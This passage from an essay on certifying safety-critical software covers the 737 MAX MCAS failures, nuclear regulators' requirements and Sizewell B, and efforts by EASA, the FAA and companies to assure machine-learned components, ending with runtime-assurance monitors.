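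The standard may deserve only part of the credit. Rushby lists other likely causes, including a few companies' long experience, slow change from one generation of aircraft to the next, and scrupulous accident investigation. He worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without that background. If he is right, another industry could adopt the same objectives and get worse results.

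According to incident reports, essentially all the flight-software failures Rushby knew of happened because engineers had correctly implemented wrong requirements. None came from programming mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It ran only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor then showed that the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

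On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, automatic commands pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the two sensors' readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, MCAS acted on the higher one, and another 157 people died.

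*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, examines how Boeing assessed the risk that MCAS would activate when it should not. Boeing classed this hazard as major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabilizer's movement and correct it immediately. It had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but its engineers only made the stabilizer move. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which also shakes the captain's control column and sets off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. In the real emergencies, crews faced all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

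If Boeing had classed the hazard as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Unlike the reactor trip, MCAS did not use a vote among sensors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, which listed MCAS's dependence on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

Boeing had little evidence for its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move little more than one degree. On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted ten seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traces the assumption to guidance for test flights, but test pilots know which fault is coming.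 The review team found no studies to support the four-second figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events they expected.

Many people knew something about MCAS. Boeing originally designed it for high-speed turns, and its engineers analysed combinations of failures using Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. During flight tests, they extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the extension and left its rating unchanged. The review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, because Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case.

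The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and had briefed disconnected groups. The agency received a summary of the hazard analysis without the detailed assumptions behind it. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS, partly because the draft operating manual no longer covered it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

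The rules for modified aircraft made it easier to overlook the connection between MCAS and the sensor. They focused attention on the parts that Boeing had changed and any others those changes affected. MCAS was new to the 737, but the angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged, and MCAS did not affect them. The danger came from MCAS's dependence on data from an existing sensor.

Investigators differ in how much they blame the standards and how much they blame Boeing for not following them. The House staff noted that both Boeing and the FAA considered the aircraft compliant, and concluded that a regulatory system that lets a compliant aircraft crash twice is "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many places where Boeing's process fell short of ARP4754A, the edition it had agreed to follow. Some requirements were not traceable, and engineers recorded their assumptions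 separately from the requirements, with no obvious way to check that the assumptions still held. Nobody carried out an integrated safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function, although ARP4754A had guidance that Boeing should have used. Better use of the existing standard would probably have prevented the crashes. But the review team also thought that certification involves so many small details that people may lose the "big picture", and a longer list of objectives could make that worse.

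Unlike a neural network, MCAS was understandable as a piece of software. Its engineers could state the threshold, the speed of the stabilizer and the five-second delay, and after the crashes investigators could work out what it had done and Boeing could redesign it. The engineers did not adequately understand how MCAS, a faulty sensor and a startled crew would behave together. The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because experience has taught it that hazards often come from unexpected interactions between systems. The whole aircraft went through certification, but the safety analysis still treated the pieces separately.

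## What nuclear regulators require engineers to know

Nuclear regulators also worry that engineers may understand a piece of software but not how it will behave as part of a larger system. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), usually called the common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software observes that the plant around a computer determines most of the computer's safety requirements, but guidance often concentrates on checking the code.

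Eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, including Britain, Canada, China and South Korea, produced this document, which is not law. They use "shall" for positions that all of them agreed on and "should" for those that most of them support. The US regulator, the NRC, joined the meetings and published the 2015 edition as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use. In the 2022 edition, the members note the growing drive to use artificial intelligence in nuclear plants and write that their positions "continue to apply" to it.

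### Three kinds of evidence

At the start of a project, the plant's operator must agree with the regulator on what evidence it will produce and when. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires evidence about the quality of the development process, the adequacy of the product, and the competence of the staff at every stage. The operator must link each item of evidence to a specific safety claim, because the three kinds of evidence may not establish anything if they are unrelated.

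The developer of a neural network could supply much of this evidence. It could document how it collected the data and trained the model, and show that its staff were well qualified. Evidence about the product is much harder to produce because it must show that the specification is adequate and that the software implements it correctly, and a network trained on examples may have no specification to start from.

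The regulators also think that nobody can establish the safety of a complex digital system by testing or operating experience alone, for a reason separate from the number of failure-free trials required. If an operator claims that a certain class of dangerous events will happen less than once in a given number of hours, the claim assumes that engineers have identified every event in that class. Hours of testing can't show that they have, so engineers also need accurate descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the accidents it might face.

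### A structure that outsiders can follow

The common position defines complexity as the degree to which a design is difficult to understand and verify, so regulators who ask for simple software are asking for software that people can understand. They want a "simple modular structure", in which each module performs a few clearly defined functions and interacts with the others as little as possible. Reviewers and regulators who did not write the requirements must be able to trace where each one came from and check which part of the system implements it.

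Nuclear regulators specify many coding rules, whereas DO-178C lets developers choose their own. As far as possible, the program must run in a direct and fixed sequence, and it must never allocate extra memory while running. Programmers must avoid procedures that call themselves. They must also put ease of reading ahead of ease of writing, and must not use tricks that save space or time but make the code harder to read. These rules make the program's behaviour predictable and let an analyst work out what it will do without running it.

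A neural network does surprisingly well on some of these rules. The small trip classifier described earlier would do the same multiplications and additions in the same order every time:

| Rule | Trained trip classifier |
|---|---|
| Run in a fixed sequence | Easy to meet |
| Use arrays of fixed length and no extra memory | Easy to meet |
| Avoid floating-point arithmetic unless it helps safety | Possible, if engineers round the weights and check the network again |
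| Give each shared variable only one meaning | Nobody assigned meanings to the inner units |
| Trace the code to the software requirements | Possible for the program that runs the network, but not for its 4,545 trained numbers |
| Include nothing unnecessary | Hard to show, because nobody knows what each number is for |

So the classifier can satisfy most of the rules about how a program runs. The rules about what the parts mean and why they are there are harder for it to meet, and an outside reviewer depends on those rules to check the design. A frozen network can also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still be wrong for a reason nobody has noticed.

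Regulators also require engineers to analyse all the states of the system, identify the hazardous ones and define the set of safe ones. Engineers may use only components whose safe states they can observe, so that they can detect any departure from those states. If a fault occurs, the system must move to a state that they have shown to be safe, even if it loses electrical power. The pressure trip does this by letting the control rods fall. The classifier's output is easy to observe too, but "carry on" is safe only when the reactor is healthy. The output can also be "carry on" when one sensor is stuck and the network, by averaging the readings, misses a dangerous pressure.

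### Limits on reliability claims

Nuclear regulators accept only limited claims of reliability, even for software that engineers can read. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software calls for "extreme caution" about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. It accepts that no one can precisely measure such a system's actual reliability.

An operator also can't reach the figure by combining weak systems. Four systems that each fail once in ten demands would all fail together only once in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but the common position rules out such claims. The operator can't use a second, different system to make up for missing evidence that either system meets its specification. Where a plant needs two different safety systems and one uses a computer, most of the regulators recommend considering a simple second system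 that doesn't use a computer. Britain had already done this at Sizewell B.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear power station to rely on a computer-based system as its main automatic protection. Like the pressure trip, the primary protection system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed. But all four ran the same software, which The Independent reported was 100,000 lines long. The duplication protected against hardware failures but not against a programming error, which would affect every channel at once.

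According to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for the British safety authorities, British practice allowed a redundant system without diversity to claim at best one failure in 100,000 demands, and the identical software called for a weaker claim than that. In 1991 the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, judged that it could accept about one in 10,000 if the software fully met a demanding "special case procedure". It considered one in 100,000 impractical to demonstrate with the techniques then available.

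The station's safety analysis required less than that. It allowed the computer to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and a separate hard-wired system at most once in 10,000. The regulator wanted evidence of greater reliability than the plant needed, which left a margin in case the evidence was weaker than it looked.

**The second system.** According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the computer would protect against all faults and the hard-wired system against the "less unlikely" ones. Invented figures show why this division makes sense. If a fault occurs once a year and the computer fails once in 1,000 demands, the reactor would face an unprotected fault about once in 1,000 years. Adding a hard-wired system that fails once in 10,000 demands lengthens the interval to about 10 million years, provided the two systems fail independently. For a fault that occurs once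 in 10,000 years, the computer alone gives the same interval.

The primary and secondary systems are easier to accept as independent than two programs would be. FAU's *Fallstudien* (2021), a set of German university lecture slides, describes the secondary system as discrete analogue circuits, so it could not share a software fault with the primary. Both systems could still fail if their designers had misunderstood the reactor in the same way.

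The inspectorate refused to consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer from 1991, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. The full procedure also covered the correctness of the requirements, the quality of the programming tools, and later changes to the software.

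Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, reports on part of the independent assessment. Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The analysts used MALPAS, a toolset that can compare what a section of code computes with a mathematical statement of what it should compute. The analysis was retrospective because the programmers had already written the software. Tools of this kind handled only a limited range of programming constructs, so analysts often had to translate the code into a form the tool could read. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this translation was slow and could introduce errors.

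A compiler might change a program's behaviour, so even a correct source program might not match the instructions in the finished machine. Ward cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers on showing that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code.

Testers also ran the complete system on simulated plant signals, at about five minutes per test. At that speed, one test rig running continuously would take 16 days to complete the 4,600 failure-free tests needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take more than five months. Those times are manageable, provided the tests are realistic.

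In an open letter, a task force of the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in such a long program. The task force found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. It suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate replied to the letter but did not think it raised any new safety issues. The station began operating in 1995.

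The critics had a point about size. Littlewood and colleagues later made a related recommendation that designers avoid unnecessary functions and isolate the most critical ones, because licensing had often proved difficult and expensive. Their report does not suggest that the effort at Sizewell B was wasted, and Britain has kept the method. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) describes a similar MALPAS analysis for Hinkley Point C, which must take place before anyone loads fuel into the reactors.

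This software was easier to assess than a neural network because engineers had a specification, could read the source code and could test the system on realistic emergencies. Even so, the plant's safety analysis depended only on the software failing less than once in 1,000 demands, and the plant had a computer-free backup for the more likely faults.

### Hanford B and Chernobyl

The nuclear industry did not always meet the standard of understanding that people now hold up as an example to AI developers. Its first full-scale reactor ran into an effect its designers had not allowed for.

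Engineers started the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944 to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. After a few hours at about nine megawatts, its power began to fall. The operators pulled out control rods to compensate, but by evening the chain reaction had stopped. It restarted the next day, then faded again.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does. Most of it comes from the decay of another product of the chain reaction, iodine-135. If I is the amount of iodine, X the amount of xenon and φ the flow of neutrons, the xenon changes at a rate of roughly

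dX/dt = λ₁I − λ₂X − σφX

The first term is xenon formed from iodine, the second is xenon lost to decay, and the third is xenon destroyed by neutrons. As the reactor ran, xenon accumulated until it absorbed too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. After the shutdown the xenon decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reactor recovered. The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi recognised the pattern within days.

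More fuel could overcome the xenon, and the reactor had room for it. The physicists' design had called for 1,500 fuel tubes, but engineers at DuPont, which built the reactor, had provided 2,004 as a precaution. With the extra tubes loaded, the reactor reached full power early in 1945.

DuPont's case is a fair objection to the idea that engineers must understand everything before they build, because its margin covered a gap in knowledge that nobody had identified. But the unknown effect happened to shut the reactor down. If it had strengthened the chain reaction instead, space for more fuel would not have helped. The physicists could also diagnose the problem quickly because they understood the rest of the reactor well enough to recognise the nine-hour half-life. Software designers rarely have a margin equivalent to DuPont's spare tubes.

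Xenon also played a part at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. On the night of 26 April 1986, operators were preparing a test at Unit 4 when the reactor's power fell far below the planned level. Xenon built up because there were immediately fewer neutrons to destroy it, while iodine already in the fuel kept producing it. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep the reactor running. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but only about eight remained.

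The operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button. Each control rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system strengthened the reaction there. Boiling coolant strengthened it further, and the reactor exploded.

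In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, but it revised this view in a 1992 report known as INSAG-7. Tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had revealed the problem with the control rods in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it before the accident. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators knew about the 15-rod minimum, but thought its purpose was to control how power was distributed in the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it, and the control room did not display the figure conveniently.

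The designers therefore knew how the system could fail, much as some people at Boeing knew how MCAS worked. That knowledge had not reached the people who needed it or led to a timely design change. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software now requires descriptions that include unintended behaviour and that users, designers and assessors all understand in the same way. The nuclear standard is worth copying partly because the industry learned some of it from failures like this one.

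### How nuclear regulators judge AI

The nuclear industry has long considered whether to use neural networks. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues advised against using them in high-integrity systems, because the networks could behave unpredictably and their recommendations were hard to validate. Regulators are now more open to them, though their technical objections have hardly changed.

In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) encourage beneficial uses of AI and sort applications by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. A model that helps to design a safety system could introduce a serious error, but engineers would have time to check its work. A model that controls the plant may leave no time for a person to intervene,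 so it must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm when it doesn't.

A failure may also matter more than it first appears to. The regulators give the example of a model that analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns. These shut down the reactor, so the plant needs its protection system more often, even though the model does not act on any safety system directly.

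The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission apply the old principle that technology should be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse and understand its failures. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of today's systems and readily notice when one is malfunctioning. Many AI systems, by contrast, give operators little information about how an input leads to an output. Operators might distrust such a system when it is right, or come to trust it so completely that they stop checking it.

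The regulators' most serious objection is that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of an AI component. At Sizewell B, engineers could use a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer to work out what backup the plant needed. They can't do that calculation with any confidence for an AI component without a defensible figure. The regulators think testing alone can't supply one because most AI systems have far too many internal states.

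The regulators suggest making the system safe through other parts of the design. Conventional equipment could restrict the AI's outputs so that every permitted output is safe, or an independent system could deal with the consequences of a bad one. Later attempts at certification develop this idea of a monitor with a simple backup. In some uses, the benefit may outweigh the risk. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box could spare workers radiation exposure, while the chance of it damaging the container might be negligible.

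This approach only partly fits the common position. A hard-wired trip beside a trained classifier could keep the reactor safe when the classifier fails. But under the common position, diversity cannot replace evidence about each component, so the pairing would not justify counting the classifier as a safety system, and the hard-wired trip would need its own evidence.

The joint paper is not formal guidance, and a use of AI that one country accepts will not automatically be acceptable in another. When the regulators wrote it, the nuclear industry had little experience with AI in safety applications. They did not expect agreed AI standards for nuclear power in the near future, and recommended starting from existing standards and looking for gaps.

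*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator, reports that current AI applications generally lack a specification of their expected behaviour, and that people cannot see how they reach decisions. Both problems make hazard analysis very difficult. An analyst studying a conventional component can ask what happens if it does something other than its stated job, but for a trained model the analyst may lack both a precise statement of the job and a list of the ways the model could depart from it.

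Adelard also identifies a lack of traceability of design intent. In the spoiler example, a reviewer could trace a line of code back to the engineer's intention. A model's developers express much of their intention through the examples they choose. If the model behaves strangely, nobody can trace a particular intention to a number in the model, or easily tell whether the developers had that intention.

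The missing specification also weakens testing. Testers can compare a model's answers with labelled examples, but without a specification they can't be sure which other cases to try. Adelard warns that tests may miss edge cases in poorly behaved models. Models that keep learning in service are harder still, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases, so it mostly discusses models that stop learning before deployment.

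Like the common position, Adelard recommends studying the whole system before the AI component. It identifies potential uses in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, examining inspection images and guiding robots at decommissioned sites. Many proposals concern design and maintenance, where people may be able to verify the output before acting on it.

AI may also reach safety systems indirectly, through commercial products. Adelard expects these to contain more and more code written by language models. Such code poses a different problem from a trained model that makes the safety decision itself, because engineers can read the code, trace it to requirements and analyse it as they did the software at Sizewell B. They can do this only if they know what the code is supposed to do and the supplier lets them see it.

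## Attempts to certify machine-learned components

Aviation companies have already taken trained models to their regulators, so we have some idea of where the usual evidence fails and what regulators will accept instead. The US and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, agree that existing standards are not enough for such models. EASA wrote general guidance before approving anything, while the FAA preferred to learn from individual projects.

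### Where the usual evidence breaks

For the ground spoilers, engineers could follow a documented chain from a written requirement to a line of code and a test. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe three places where a trained model breaks that chain. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved.

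The process fails first at the requirements. An engineer can write "detect other aircraft", but only the labelled examples define what an aircraft looks like in a hazy camera image from two kilometres away. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice that a million images contain too few gliders than that a written requirement leaves them out.

Traceability fails next, because people can't interpret the weights and therefore can't link a particular weight to the requirement it serves or identify one that serves none.

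Structural coverage could expose the unrequested test mode in the spoiler code, but it doesn't help with a neural network. Every neuron takes part in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If a tester gives the trip classifier one set of four readings, the program does all its multiplications, whether or not the answer is right.

Testers could measure something finer, such as which units are switched on. With four readings as input, the 64 units in the classifier's first layer can be on or off in up to 679,121 combinations, so this measure would at least distinguish running one test from running a thousand. But no requirement specifies a purpose for any of these combinations, so an engineer who found an untested one wouldn't know whether it was a fault.

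### The Collins cruise-level adviser

When a company proposes something the FAA's rules do not cover, the company and the agency can agree on an "issue paper", which records what evidence the agency will accept. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the altitude but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

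The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needed only assurance level D. Such a minor function was chosen so that Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a network requires without putting flights at much risk.

Collins described the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate. It also documented where the training data came from, how it prepared the data and how it trained the network. It supplied test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper, applicable to several categories of equipment, that set out how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The network received no easier treatment for being one component of a larger program.

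Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if the applicant supplies good enough data. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because an issue paper is an agreement on how to show compliance, not a finding that a finished product complies. Level D also avoids much of the difficulty, because at that level DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from code to low-level requirements.

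The missing requirements were probably a smaller problem too, because a conventional algorithm could already do the job. Collins could presumably compare the network with the algorithm on as many simulated flights as it liked. A team that trains a network to find aircraft in camera images has no such algorithm to compare it with.

### Learning assurance

EASA developed its method partly through two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds avionics based on neural networks. The first study, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a system that uses a camera to guide landings. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a system for detecting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second study.

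The central idea is learning assurance, which EASA's 2024 guidance defines as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to inputs outside its training data, and tolerate disturbances. Learning assurance shifts the focus of conventional assurance from requirements and code to data and training.

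The work follows nine steps, illustrated here with an invented requirement to spot a light aircraft two kilometres away in daylight:

1. **Set the requirements.** Engineers state the function, the performance they need and the operating domain, as they would for any system.
2. **Manage the data.** The team collects and labels images that match the requirements, then divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
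3. **Plan the learning.** Before training starts, the team chooses the candidate designs, the measures of success, the rule for picking a winner, and the hardware and software.
4. **Train.** The team trains the candidates, compares them on the validation images and keeps the best.
5. **Verify the learning.** The team runs the chosen model on the test images and estimates how well it will do on new ones. Safety analysts receive the cases it got wrong.
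6. **Implement the model.** Engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. **Verify the converted model.** They check its speed and memory use, and whether the conversion has made it less accurate.
8. **Check the data independently.** Reviewers confirm that the team used the data correctly and that the images represent the conditions in the requirements.
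9. **Verify the whole system.** Engineers test it against the original requirements in the conventional way.

EASA and Daedalean describe a W-shaped process for developing machine-learned components. On a diagram, it goes down from the requirements to training, up to verification of the learning, down to implementation and up to the finished system. Conventional development follows a V, with one descent and one ascent.

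The test images in the fifth step are useful only if the team has not already used them to choose between models. If the team tries enough models on the same test set, one may do well by luck. For a similar reason, Littlewood and Wright would not let a repaired program simply repeat its old test.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. Statistics textbooks give a simple version. Suppose a finished model gets a fraction ê of n independent test images wrong. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate e satisfies

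e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 100,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.004. If the detector gets 1% of the test images wrong, its true error rate is no more than about 1.4%. Reducing that term to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images. The 3/n rule needs far fewer, but it applies only to tests without failures, and a vision model will almost certainly make some mistakes. Both formulas assume that the mix of test images matches the mix the detector will see in flight.

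Cima and colleagues report that the two studies investigated every step of the process, but they identify matters for further research and trial certifications. In 2024, EASA still had no accepted way to show that a model met some of the more demanding objectives at the highest assurance levels. A separate research project was looking for practical ways to establish the limit on errors. Werner (2026) adds in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on defining the operating domain and tracing it through to the network.

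That gap matters because the operating domain partly replaces traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the system was meant to handle. Learning assurance could catch the trip classifier that averages its sensors, provided the operating domain stated that a sensor may stick, because reviewers would then look for stuck sensors in the data and find none. The network's developers have to anticipate the fault, whereas the written two-out-of-four rule tolerates a faulty sensor even if nobody has listed the way it fails.

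### The Daedalean traffic detector

Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne turned the traffic detector into a product called PilotEye. It uses cameras to look for hazards such as drones, gliders and aircraft that have no transponder to broadcast their position. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, and EASA agreed to review the system at the same time.

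PilotEye is a much harder case than the cruise-level adviser. Its developers wanted approval at level C, where DO-178C requires statement coverage and a trace from the code to low-level requirements. They also had no conventional algorithm that could reliably determine whether an image contained an aircraft.

EASA's guidance on machine learning was not binding. After companies proposed using neural networks, EASA therefore issued a special condition, which is an extra requirement for novel designs, titled *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). It requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the guidance. EASA explained that the existing rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethical assessment.

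The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported in June that the two regulators had completed two of four planned audits and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of the year. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri in an interview for Vertical magazine that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators. But in October the pilots' association AOPA wrote that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

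There is little sign that this has changed. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, proposed rules and research but mentions no approved product. It describes AI assistance for aircrews as an application people are exploring. EASA could have left out an approval, but it would have had good reason to include one.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. The information must also be timely and suitably detailed. Because different people need different information, EASA divides explainability into two kinds.

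Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators. They need to find the causes of the model's outputs, the limits of its abilities, and any errors or biases. Operational explainability serves pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and decide how much to trust it. A pilot with seconds to act could not use the detailed account of the network's layers that might help an engineer.

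Bezzecchi and colleagues mention several ways to meet these needs, including using more interpretable designs and producing heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output. A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, so someone still has to show that it is reliable.

In its guidance, EASA aims to open the black box "as much as practicable" but accepts that developers may not always succeed. They must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that a system is unsuitable for a safety-critical role if people cannot understand its inputs, processing and decisions, and that calling a system AI does not justify understanding it less.

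The pilots' position is closer to the standard engineers apply to conventional avionics. But if applied strictly, it would exclude almost any large neural network, including a traffic detector that might prevent collisions.

### What EASA would allow

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, separately from assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes every decision. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all.

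Three documents show how EASA's policy has developed:

| | Guidance, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Non-binding objectives | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Wider guidance, open for comment |
| Authority of the AI | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |
| Techniques | Mainly learning from labelled examples | Learning from labelled or unlabelled examples | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

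Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and symbolic AI reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

The proposed rules respond to the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that their comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for Proposed Issue 03 closed in August. EASA (2026) describes this document as the last guidance planned under its current programme.

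EASA's 2024 guidance bars trained models from levels A and B. Models trained on labelled examples can reach level C at most, and those trained on unlabelled data only level D. EASA cited limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives, and said it would revisit the restriction once it had more experience.

The 2025 proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be, at least at first. EASA told Halldale that the proposal bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

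Proposed Issue 03 may make the limit more flexible. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the document's opening chapters, the required assurance could drop by one level for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so level A functions would remain closed to trained models.

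If EASA reduced the requirement for some level B functions to level C, a trained model could qualify for them without anyone having worked out how to assure it at level B. A reasonable argument for doing this is that certification has traditionally considered the harm a system causes when it fails but given no credit for the accidents it prevents. If a traffic detector misses a glider, the pilot is often no worse off than without the detector. But EASA would also need good evidence of the benefit, which testers would struggle to measure because accidents are so rare.

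### A joint standard

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both regulators accept. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft uses learning assurance and a W-shaped process, and DO-178C still applies to the ordinary software that runs the model.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard's first edition in mid-2026, but the committee now aims for the end of that year, and the document is still a draft. The draft covers only levels C and D because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its new rules.

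The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of the finished model and show that the model meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
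- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

The objection seems right. Reviewers can't read a network the way they read the finished code of conventional software, so the argument has to rely more on evidence about the process. A team could follow all nine steps carefully and still produce a model that averages its sensor readings.

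The FAA's list would not give engineers the missing understanding either, because every item concerns data or outputs, not what the parts of the model do. The FAA also calls a model's behaviour "intended" if the input lies inside the operating domain and "unintended" if it lies outside. Engineers usually use "unintended" differently, to include behaviour that can occur under normal conditions, such as the spoiler code's test mode, which could raise the panels.

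Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when glare blinds a camera. Like learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence about the data, training, testing and later operation. It is not yet a full international standard.

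### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also limit what a trained model can do, even if nobody fully understands the model. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor checks whether each action the model proposes would keep the system within safe limits, and a simple backup takes over if it wouldn't. Engineers can build the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism by conventional methods, so the safety argument depends mostly on parts they understand.

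Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, a task that EASA has studied with Boeing. The backup is to brake to a stop. If the aircraft moves at speed v, the brakes slow it at a rate a, and the system takes t seconds to react, it needs a stopping distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

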